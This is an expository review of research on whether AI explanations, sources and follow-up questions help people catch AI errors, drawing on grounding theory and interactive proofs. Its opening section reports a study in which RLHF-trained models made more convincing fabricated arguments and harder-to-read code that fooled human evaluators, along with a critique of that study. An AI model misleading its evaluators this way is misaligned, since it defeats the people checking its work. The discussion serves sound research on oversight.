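*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, which they could consult. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests on it. The training hardly changed how often the models were right, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. In two versions of the reading task, which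 used different reward models, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2%. The share of wrong programs that students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. In the first version of the reading task, readers misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The untrained model's wrong answers were often easy to spot, for instance because it defended one answer at the start of its argument and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read. Some passed every test the students thought of but failed the benchmark's own tests.

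There is good reason to doubt that ordinary training has effects this large. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the earlier study's code and describe several faults. In the reading task, the model that assigned the rewards never saw the passage. The model in training saw only the start of it, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. The model in training therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could earn rewards only by sounding convincing.

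Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the reading task with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, and training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they accept that training on human approval can in principle teach models to mislead. Given their criticism, the study by Wen and colleagues is weak evidence about how models normally turn out, but it is still a fair demonstration that people find a model's errors harder to reject when its training rewarded arguments for sounding plausible rather than for being true.

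### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An AI system can also give readers evidence instead of an argument. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, a 2023 paper by Chenglei Si and colleagues, compared the two. People checked factual claims using an LLM's explanations, passages retrieved by a search, or both. They were faster with the explanations than with the passages and about as accurate, but they tended to believe the explanations even when these were wrong. People who had both did no better than people who had only the passages. Each condition had only 16 people.

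The experiment with Theta was much larger and tested links to sources. Each of the 308 participants answered eight questions. Theta was right on four and wrong on four. In each set of four, one of Theta's answers came alone, one with an explanation, one with three links, and one with both an explanation and links.

| Given with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Would ask a follow-up (Theta right) | Would ask a follow-up (Theta wrong) |
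|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

In the first two rows, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, as expected for questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between these two increases. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = 0.002). With both an explanation and sources, people accepted about as many wrong answers as they did with neither.

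The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, unlike some of the links AI systems give, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still usually ended up with the wrong answer. They were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open any. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

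Some wrong explanations contained visible contradictions. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at around 213 million and South America's at around 430 million, which makes the share about half. In another, it said skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally in three of the 12 wrong explanations, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the questions.

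None of the 12 explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so a reader who rejected all the contradictory explanations and no others would have caught a quarter of the errors without rejecting any right answers. Participants rejected fewer than a third of the contradictory explanations, although noticing the contradiction took at most a simple division. The absence of a contradiction is much weaker evidence, since by the formula above it multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33, which raises an even chance to 57%.

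### Who wants to ask a question

After each answer, participants could write a follow-up question for Theta or say they were satisfied. An explanation cut the share who asked a question from about two-thirds to 28%, whether Theta was right or wrong. With sources, participants asked more questions when Theta was wrong.

People who rejected Theta's answer wrote a question 56.6% of the time, compared with 33.4% for people who accepted it. When Theta was wrong, the gap widened to 67.5% against 33.4%. Two-thirds of the people who accepted a wrong answer wrote no question, although they had the most to gain from asking. People who already doubted an answer would be more likely both to reject it and to question it, so these figures don't show that asking makes people more sceptical.

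Kim and colleagues sorted a random sample of 200 questions, some of which fell into more than one category:

- **Related content (61.0%):** for example, when is a good time of year to scuba dive at a sunken city.
- **Requests for sources or explanations (28.5%):** for example, what sources Theta was using.
- **Doubt or disagreement (14.5%):** for example, a participant pointed out that 213 isn't two-thirds of 430.

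Only 1.5% of the questions pointed out a contradiction in the explanation. But a question can be useful without expressing doubt. One participant wanted to know whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went to space first. They had received only the date for cockroaches and asked for the name and year of the jellyfish mission. The researchers counted this question as related content, but an accurate reply would have shown which animal went first.

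Theta never replied to the questions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether questioning it would have helped. In the earlier study with 16 people, ChatGPT did reply. Participants first answered three questions each, chatting with ChatGPT as much as they liked, and accepted nine of the 13 answers that it initially got wrong. They then tried the same questions again with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases they submitted the same answer as before. The other three went from wrong to right, but in two of those ChatGPT had switched to the right answer too.

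Participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for greater confidence was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer, which is poor evidence since it can repeat a mistake. The study was too small to rule out a benefit from questioning, especially since most first-round answers were already right.

### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Theta's explanations all supported the answer given. Palod and colleagues tested whether other kinds of explanation work better. In their study, 125 high-school graduates each judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

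Five groups of 25 people saw R1's answers. One group saw only the answer, and the others each saw it with R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. Another model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so they were post-hoc explanations.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
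|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.4 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.5 |

The paper doesn't report d′, which is calculated here from the two acceptance rates. (Its accuracy figures also vary a little. An appendix gives 53.1% for the answer alone and 57.5% for the summary, which fit the acceptance rates better.)

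Palod and colleagues conclude that traces, summaries and one-sided arguments "can hinder the detection of incorrect AI answers", and that only two-sided arguments improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support the first conclusion only for one-sided arguments. Seeing the trace made people accept more right answers, but they accepted almost exactly the same share of wrong answers as people who saw nothing. People who saw the summary accepted slightly fewer wrong answers. The trace and the two-sided arguments also produced about the same d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

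The experiment is too small to show that traces help, either. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each group, the trace's true effect could be to lower or raise acceptance of wrong answers by up to 14 percentage points. Its gain in d′ over no explanation could be between about −0.1 and 0.9. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if each person's four judgments were independent.

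The paper's significance tests compare every other group with the two-sided group, but don't compare the trace with the answer alone. Two of the 12 tests of people's judgments were significant. Compared with people who saw both sides, those who saw only the answer were less accurate (p = 0.032), and those who saw the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for 12 tests. In a simpler comparison in the paper, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The evidence for two-sided arguments is promising but thin. Si and colleagues had also found that two-sided arguments reduced overreliance, but not that they worked better than retrieved passages.

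A case against an answer isn't always informative. R1's answer to the integral, π²/4 − 2, was correct, but the model that wrote the arguments still had to produce reasons to doubt it. It warned that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or get a sign wrong, and said the wrong sign would give π²/4 + 2. That was another of the options, but R1 didn't choose it, so R1 can't have made that mistake. A reader who noticed this would see that the objection didn't apply, but one who couldn't follow the calculation might only become warier.

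People's ratings were again a poor guide. In 83.0% of cases, they found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although another model had written it afterwards. They found the trace helpful in only 56.5%. This fits *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), in which people rated R1's raw traces harder to follow than summaries or post-hoc explanations. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they didn't.

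### When explanations improve discrimination

Explanations had little chance to help in these experiments. Palod and colleagues deliberately recruited people who knew enough to engage with the explanations but not enough to verify the answers. Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the internet. Half the explanations their participants saw came without sources, and participants had little to check those against except their own intuition.

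Explanations did better where readers had the relevant facts in front of them, as in the LSAT study and the large mazes with highlighted routes. The LSAT explanations helped people whether the AI's prediction was right or wrong, so a general increase in trust can't account for the benefit. LSAT questions and mazes have little in common except that readers can compare the explanation with the problem itself. Both tasks at least partly met the conditions for a checkable claim, whereas Theta's readers often had no source for a fact other than Theta.

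Yet some results from Palod and colleagues suggest that explanations can also help people who couldn't solve the problem themselves. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, they correctly judged 46.7% of answers shown without an explanation, compared with 51.2% to 58.9% with the four kinds of explanation. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they did best without an explanation, judging 80.0% correctly. Splitting such a small sample by familiarity makes these figures very uncertain, but they don't fit the idea that explanations simply overwhelm people who know little.

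Explanations that merely raise acceptance can still help if an AI system is usually right, because people who accept more of its answers will usually end up with more right answers. In the experiment with Theta, showing an explanation with the sources, rather than the sources alone, raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. The gain outweighs the loss once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, provided people would respond the same way to a more accurate system. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are right far more often than Theta was.

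With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would gain about six correct answers per hundred questions from the explanation and lose fewer than one. That would help someone settling trivia questions but hinder someone whose job is to find the five errors, because people caught 31.8% of Theta's errors with sources alone and only 23.1% with sources and an explanation.

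## Common ground in conversation and in AI text

People who wanted to ask Theta a question got no reply. In conversation, a confused listener can interrupt, and the speaker can explain again. The psychologist Herbert Clark and colleagues developed a theory of how people use such exchanges to make sure they understand each other. The theory helps explain what readers lose when an explanation reaches them as finished text, and how much of that they can regain in a chat.

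### How people establish that they understand each other

Common ground is what the people in a conversation mutually take to be shared, such as knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Each person has to believe it and also believe that the others do. Grounding is the process by which they add to their common ground.

Clark and Edward Schaefer argued in *Contributing to Discourse* (1989) that a contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, a speaker says something for a partner to consider. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of having understood it, and the speaker recognizes that evidence. Uttering the words doesn't count as telling or asking the partner something until both phases are complete.

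Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, illustrate this with an exchange from a collection of recorded English conversations. Alan begins, "Now, um, do you and your husband have a j- car". Barbara has to work out that "j-" is a false start. She replies "have a car?", which shows Alan that she followed the first part of his question and had trouble with the end. Alan says "yeah", and Barbara then says "no", meaning they don't have one.

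On Clark and Schaefer's account, Alan succeeded in asking his question only when Barbara said "no", rather than in his first turn, because an answer that fits the question is evidence that she had understood it. Her "have a car?" was itself a small contribution, which Alan accepted with "yeah", and both turns were part of the acceptance phase of his question.

A listener may not notice that anyone has spoken, may notice but not catch the words, may hear the words correctly but not understand them, or may understand what the speaker meant. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, they think the listener, Barbara, understood "do you and your husband" but heard "have a car" without understanding it.

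Speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as a nod, an "uh huh", a relevant reply or continued attention, and don't take silence as enough. Some kinds of evidence are stronger than others. In *Conversational Grounding*, Mohapatra, Hassan and colleagues (2024) labelled thousands of utterances from two collections of dialogues and rated how firmly the partners had established each piece of information. They gave the highest rating when a listener repeated the information back, a medium one for "okay" or a reply that used the information, and a low one when the listener just moved on.

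How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is that the partners mutually believe they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. In a study of British directory enquiries, for example, callers repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time, since a number that is only roughly right is useless. Two partners can also have different criteria. A father teaching his five-year-old a game may keep testing the boy's understanding long after the boy is satisfied.

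People may check that they agree on a conclusion more carefully than they check that they agree on the reasons for it. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes an experiment by Andrew Monk in which people planned the layout of a bank. Giving them a shared written report improved their memory of the arguments but had no significant effect on their memory of the solutions. Poelitz and colleagues take this to mean that people had already made sure they agreed on the solutions, but had let arguments pass unless someone objected. A reader who wants only the answer may likewise let an AI's explanation pass without checking it.

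In *Referring as a Collaborative Process* (1986), Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs added that people minimise the work both partners do between them, not just the listener's. Offering something rough and letting the partner help often takes less joint work than preparing each sentence carefully to get it right first time. One speaker in Clark and Brennan's examples mentions "a man called Annegra?", with a rising tone that invites correction. The partner says yes, Allegra, and the speaker goes on with the right name.

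Establishing common ground helps later in the conversation. Galati and Brennan (2010) describe how a speaker may introduce an unfamiliar object with a long, tentative description, then shorten it once the partner has accepted or changed it. The partners also adopt each other's terms.

### Taking part and overhearing

If partners build understanding together, someone who hears the same words without taking part should understand less. Michael Schober and Clark tested this in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989). One person told another how to arrange 12 figures, while a third, who could listen but not join in, tried to arrange them too. All three were strangers at the start, so the two who talked had no shared history. The addressees still arranged the figures more accurately than the overhearers. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) list this among the results that confirm the theory.

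This is probably because the speaker moves on when the addressee is satisfied. If the speaker describes a figure as an ice skater and the addressee says "okay", an overhearer who is still choosing between two figures cannot ask for more detail. Overhearers may also have had less reason to concentrate, which would explain part of the difference.

The experiment measured how well people understood the speaker, not whether they could catch errors. The speaker had the correct arrangement, so anyone who understood the speaker perfectly would get every figure right. Readers of an AI-written explanation can't assume that the explanation is correct, so they could understand it perfectly and still be wrong.

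### Printed explanations and chats

Clark and Brennan also compared media, because a technique that takes little effort in one medium may be slow or impossible in another. They list eight properties that affect grounding. The table applies them to face-to-face conversation, to an explanation that the reader can't reply to, and to a typed chat with an AI system. The answers in the first column are theirs, and the other two columns cover cases they didn't discuss.

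| Property | Meaning | Face to face | Printed explanation | Typed AI chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both partners share the same surroundings | Yes | No | No |
| Visibility | They can see each other | Yes | No | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Yes | No | No |
| Cotemporality | Messages arrive roughly as the sender produces them | Yes | No | Roughly |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | No | No |
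| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | Yes | No turns | Yes |
| Reviewability | The receiver can go back over a message | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revisability | The sender can revise privately before sending | No | Yes | Yes |

A chat is therefore much like the keyboard-and-screen conversations that Clark and Brennan described in 1991, but with more chance to revise. Speech between a person and an AI system would add audibility, and a document that both can access would provide some of what copresence does.

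A printed explanation resembles a letter in these properties, but the recipient of a letter can write back. Clark and Brennan deliberately left out one-way media such as books and television, where no acceptance phase can reach the author.

Print makes an argument easier to check because the reader can return to step 4 of the bathroom calculation and redo the division as often as they like, whereas a spoken step would be gone. Revisability also has a drawback, because a finished text shows none of the false starts and hesitations that show a listener where a speaker was unsure. Readers see a writer's doubt only if the writer chooses to show it, for example by writing "Annegra?"

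Media also differ in how much effort they require from each partner. In Clark and Brennan's account, the speaker has to compose and produce a message, and the addressee has to receive and understand it. When one person writes to another, a longer message takes more effort from both of them. An AI system can produce a thousand words in seconds, but the reader needs minutes to read them and more time to type a question about them. The effort that limits how much a person writes therefore does little to keep an AI-written explanation short.

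### Addressee or overhearer

Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, argue that speakers design each utterance for particular listeners, who rely on this to work out what it means. If a colleague says "the pump is broken", you assume they mean the pump they expect you to think of. Someone who overhears this and makes the same assumption may think of a different pump.

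Someone who chats with an AI system is arguably an addressee. The reply responds to a question they wrote, and unlike an overhearer, they can get a different explanation by saying they didn't follow the first.

In conversation, listeners can normally expect the speaker to pause for a sign that they have understood. A typical AI-written explanation arrives all at once, including steps that make no sense to someone who misread the first. If the reader then stops typing, nothing in the chat shows whether they understood it, misunderstood it or gave up. The explanation may also be poorly tailored to that reader, since the model has only the text of the conversation and whatever the product stores about them, and its training rewarded it for text that other people approved of.

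Other readers are much closer to overhearers. Someone who gets a chatbot's explanation from a colleague had no part in the exchange, and neither did the people in Palod's experiment who read traces and arguments written in advance. But unlike Schober and Clark's overhearers, these readers can reread. They also don't have to cope with shorthand that other people worked out between them, unless the text refers back to an earlier exchange.

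A chat user can thus act as an addressee, but benefits only by speaking up. Most people who accepted Theta's wrong answers had no question to ask, so they would have given Theta nothing to reply to even if it had been able to reply.

### Reading answers into an explanation

A reader who expects an explanation to suit their question may find an answer in it that isn't there. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The explanations were charts of the older kind, made by separate methods to describe a predictive model:

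- **Feature importance** shows how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered their score.
- **A counterfactual** shows the smallest set of changes that would give the applicant a different result.
- **An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve** shows how the score would change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same.

Participants got two minutes with each chart and then answered four questions from that chart alone. No chart contained enough information to answer all four. Participants mostly read correctly what a chart showed, but seldom recognised when it lacked the information a question required. Four participants took a negative contribution in the importance chart to mean that the applicant should increase that feature. All nine used the steepness or shape of the ICE curves to decide which features had mattered most to the applicant's current score, although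 the curves don't measure this.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because reading them correctly depends on details of the method that the explanations were meant to hide. The questions may have contributed, because asking someone which three factors in a chart had the biggest impact seems to imply that the chart shows this.

Showing all three charts together didn't reliably correct people, even though the charts collectively answered every question. Some participants kept to the chart they liked and took the others as confirmation. A chatbot that replied to each question with a suitable chart also often left the original misreading in place. This makes sense in terms of grounding, because if Barbara gives a relevant reply to a question, Alan assumes she found nothing wrong with the question. A system that answers a question without correcting the mistaken assumption behind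 it may give the same impression.

The researchers then built Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that checks whether the chart on screen can answer the person's question. If not, it explains why and shows a chart that can. They tested it online with 316 people, each of whom saw either importance charts or ICE curves. One group had only the chart and a short note, a second had a chatbot that explained what the chart couldn't show, and a third had the full Navigator. Afterwards, everyone answered ten questions about new applicants without a chatbot's help. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

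| Share of those six questions answered correctly | Chart only | Chatbot explains the limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance charts | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The full Navigator's advantage over each of the other conditions was significant for both kinds of chart. People could have scored better here simply by choosing "cannot tell" more often, but then they would have done worse on the four questions that the chart did answer. They did better on those too, by about 13 points with either kind of chart. (The paper's overall scores for the importance charts don't match its scores for the two kinds of question, so the separate scores are safer to quote.)

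Some of the improvement may come from extra time and questioning, rather than from explaining limits and offering another chart. People with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study than people without one, and had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant. The online study had no group that used an ordinary chatbot for the same time. Still, the full Navigator did better than the chatbot that only explained the limits, even though people spent almost the same time on the study with each.

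These results are about charts, but readers of prose can make the same kind of mistake. Palod's participants made it when they thought an argument from another model helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

### How often models try to establish understanding

An early study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), measured how often language models produce grounding acts, such as asking what someone meant or showing that a message got through. The researchers took 100 human conversations each from emotional support, language teaching and persuasion. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. On average, its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act.

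The average combines very different results. In emotional support, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their messages and GPT-3.5 did so in 10.8%. In teaching, the rates of follow-up questions were nearly equal (12.0% for people and 11.6% for GPT-3.5), but teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of messages and GPT-3.5 in 0.6%. The researchers counted an acknowledgement only if the message did nothing else, which probably widened the gap between people and GPT-3.5, because a long reply that opened with "I understand" didn't count.

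Shaikh and colleagues attribute part of the gap to training models to produce replies that people prefer. In one pair of models they compared, that training reduced follow-up questions from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages but made acknowledgements and requests for clarification more common. After the training, the model's placement of all three acts also matched people's less closely. Changing the prompt alone raised GPT-3.5's follow-up questions to 42.3%, well above the human rate.

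The earlier study examined what a model would have written in someone else's conversation. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) instead examined logs of real use from ChatGPT-type models and Bing Chat, and compared them with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of human readers.

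In the logs, the models asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, compared with 6% for users. The paper bases its claim that models clarify a third as often as humans on this comparison. But human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the difference may come largely from the assistant role.

Other differences are harder to attribute to the role. Models gave users more than they had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Users asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did. Users corrected the models in about 18% of turns and human assistants in 3%. The tasks differed between the collections, so even these comparisons are rough.

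Communication problems also tended to continue. In one of the logs, 12% of opening messages repaired or restated an earlier request. When an opening message did so, the next one did too 30% of the time. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, though some requests may just have been hard for the models throughout.

The team built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 real opening messages to compare models. A model scores by asking for clarification or following up when the message calls for it, and by just answering when it doesn't. The seven models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They scored almost perfectly on messages that needed only an answer, but when a message called for clarification or a follow-up, they responded correctly only about 2% of the time.

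The scores depend on questionable labels. Another model labeled which messages needed a clarifying question by predicting how users would react. Its predictions were only modestly better than chance, although the researchers kept only the cases it got right. One message labeled this way was "What causes tailbone pain?", which a model could reasonably answer by listing the common causes. The low scores are good evidence that those models rarely asked questions, but weaker evidence that users would have wanted them to.

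RIFTS also rewards questions about what the user wants rather than probing questions. In one experiment, clarifying questions led people to scrutinise answers less.

### Working on a puzzle with a model

Poelitz and colleagues used a task in which misunderstandings have visible results, because the number of questions asked can't show whether two partners end up understanding each other. A Helper sees a pattern of four pieces, and a Worker has to reproduce it from a set of 24, many of which look alike. Forty people, half as Helpers and half as Workers, did a practice puzzle and then four more with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received pictures of the Worker's progress.

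Pairs completed significantly more puzzles correctly when the Helper could see the work. They didn't improve significantly from one puzzle to the next, even though the same pieces reappeared. In earlier studies, pairs of people had become more efficient with practice.

When people can't see each other's work, they usually make up for it by asking more questions and describing things more fully. With GPT-4.1, however, clarifications and repairs were less common without the shared view. In one exchange, a person following GPT-4.1's instructions asked "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see their progress and went straight on to the next piece.

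Corrections didn't always last either. One Helper told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees. When the same piece came up in the next puzzle, the model placed it the old way, and the Helper had to correct it again. People adapted more readily, for instance by picking up the identification numbers that GPT-4.1 used for the pieces. The model kept using long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" where a person would write "the checkerboard".

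The study tested one model with ten people in each combination of role and view, and another model labelled the messages. Its comparison with human pairs relies on earlier experiments, many of which used speech. Newer models may well carry corrections forward more reliably.

The shared view probably helped because a Helper with both the target and a picture of the Worker's progress can compare the two and see a misplaced piece without asking. Readers of the bathroom calculation are in a similar position when they have the floor plan.

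### Can a language model have common ground?

Not all researchers who count grounding acts believe that these acts create common ground. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) state that their terms describe how an interaction works and don't imply that models understand. Poelitz and colleagues doubt that mutual knowledge and beliefs between people and language models are a sensible goal.

The case against common ground with a model is strong if one takes Clark's definitions literally. Alan intends Barbara to recognise what he means, and both try to reach the belief that she has. If a model has no intentions or beliefs, it can't do this, whatever it writes. People in conversation also make joint commitments. If Barbara agrees to call a figure "the skater" and later uses the name for a different one, Alan can fairly complain. A model may write "understood" without being bound by what it has accepted.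 It could also repeat a user's terms merely by continuing a pattern from its training text, which is full of people repeating each other's words.

Others can reply that this asks more of models than of people. Taken literally, mutual belief has endless layers, since Alan believes that Barbara believes that Alan believes, and so on. Nobody works through those layers in conversation, and some psychologists think ordinary memory accounts for much of what researchers attribute to common ground. If remembering who said what is enough for people, having the whole conversation in its input might be enough for a model. Poelitz and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies in which people and AI systems came to use the same terms for objects.

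Much of the disagreement is about whether common ground is a state of mind or an ability to coordinate. The puzzle study tests only the ability. If a model fails to carry a correction into the next puzzle, that is evidence against its having this ability. A model that reliably kept such corrections would satisfy people who care about coordination, but not those who think common ground requires intentions.

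The dispute affects how a reader should take a model's answer to "what did you mean by that?" A person can usually report what they had in mind, but a model's answer is new text, and there may have been no definite meaning behind the earlier text for it to report. The new wording may be clearer and easier to check, but it could also replace the earlier claim with a better one without the reader noticing. The reader should compare the two versions before treating the second as an explanation of the first.

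### Information lost in both directions

Failures of grounding could have serious consequences when people ask for medical advice. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, a randomised study published in Nature Medicine in 2026. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Participants used one of three language models from 2024 or, in the control group, any source they liked.

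When the researchers gave the models the descriptions directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Users left out some details of the situation, so the models couldn't use them. Information was also lost when a model mentioned a relevant condition but the user didn't include it in their answer. A doctor would normally ask about missing symptoms, but the logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied suggest that models of that period seldom asked.

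Better grounding might have fixed the first loss, but only part of the second. A user who saw several possible conditions might have understood each one and still not known which to believe. Choosing between them requires medical knowledge or some other way to check, which a clearer explanation of each condition wouldn't necessarily provide.

### Understanding a claim and finding out whether it is true

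Clark's levels go from not noticing an utterance to understanding it, but they don't include finding out whether it is true. Two versions of the bathroom calculation show why this omission matters.

In the first example, the AI system writes that 120 inches is 12 feet. The reader asks, "So the room is 12 feet long?" The system confirms it, and the reader repeats the whole calculation back. On Mohapatra and colleagues' scale, this is the firmest kind of grounding. The reader knows exactly what the system's text claims, but the claim is wrong, because a 120-inch room is 10 feet long.

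In the second, the system correctly writes that the floor has an area of 50 square feet. The reader takes this to mean 50 feet along each side, which is far too large for a bathroom, and rejects the answer. A single clarifying question would clear up the misunderstanding.

Clearing up misreadings can therefore improve how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, even if they catch no more errors. Suppose Reader B misread four of the 12 right answers that B rejected, and accepts them once someone explains. B's false alarm rate drops from 15% to 10% and d′ rises from 1.3 to 1.5, while the detection rate stays at 60%. But B might also have rejected some wrong answers because of misreadings, and clearing those up would lead B to accept those answers.

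A reader also has to understand a claim to check it. Someone who doesn't know whether "12" means inches or feet can't tell which calculation to redo. Conversation can clarify the unit, but the reader still has to do the division or measure the room to check the number.

Grounding sometimes corrects a mistake directly, as with the man called Allegra. In another of Clark and Brennan's examples, a caller gives his address as forty-nine Skipton Place, and the person taking it down repeats "forty-one". The caller says "nine", and the other person corrects the number. Both corrections worked because one partner already knew the right name or number. If the caller had given a false address, the other person would have repeated it in the same way and written down the false address.

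## Why questioning should expose errors, premise by premise

Repeating a false address back to a caller won't reveal that it is false, but asking what stands across the road might. Someone who lives there can answer at once, whereas someone who made up the address has to invent a reply, which the listener may be able to check. It seems reasonable to expect questions to expose an AI system's errors in a similar way. That expectation depends on four premises:

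1. The reader asks about the right point.
2. The reply differs according to whether the claim is true.
3. The reader can judge the reply.
4. The reader then revises their view in the right direction.

All four premises can hold for the bathroom calculation that turns 120 inches into 12 feet. The reader asks how many inches are in a foot, and the system replies 12. The reader divides 120 by 12, gets 10, and rejects the area of 60 square feet. But if the reader instead asks why the system multiplied the length by the width, it gives a correct explanation of area that is unrelated to the error and may make the wrong answer more convincing.

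Questioning exposes an error only when all four premises hold. If each holds 80% of the time when the ones before it do, questioning exposes 0.8⁴, or 41%, of errors. If each holds 60% of the time, it exposes only 13%. The 80% and 60% are invented, and the calculation leaves out correct answers that a reader might reject after a confusing reply.

### The ideal case: interactive proofs

Computer scientists have designed conversations in which the questioner is almost never convinced of a false claim. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) called them interactive proofs. A prover, which has unlimited computing power and may be dishonest, tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier can do only quick calculations, but it can ask questions. Goldwasser and colleagues compare proofs that can be "written down in a book"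 with proofs that can be "explained in class". Someone writing a book has to answer every possible question in advance, whereas a lecturer has to answer only the questions that students ask.

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He holds one in each hand, lets her look, then puts both behind his back and decides at random whether to swap them. He shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them.

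If the balls differ in colour, the friend can answer correctly every time. If they are the same colour, she can only guess, with a 1 in 2 chance of being right each time. Her chance of answering correctly ten times in a row is then (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Even if the man at first gave her claim only a 1% chance of being true, ten correct answers should raise that to about 91%. He still can't see any difference between the balls, and he never learns which one is red.

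*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives an example with the same structure that uses numbers. In a small version, dividing a square number by 7 always leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4, unless the square is a multiple of 7. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not the remainder of any square. The verifier secretly picks a random number and squares it, then either leaves the square alone or multiplies it by 3. The verifier sends the prover only the remainder after dividing the result by 7.

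The squares left alone always give 1, 2 or 4, and the multiplied ones always give 3, 5 or 6, so the prover can tell which the verifier did. Now suppose the prover makes the same claim about 2. The claim is false, because 3² is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. Multiplying a square by 2 gives 1, 2 or 4 again, each as often as before, so the prover has to guess.

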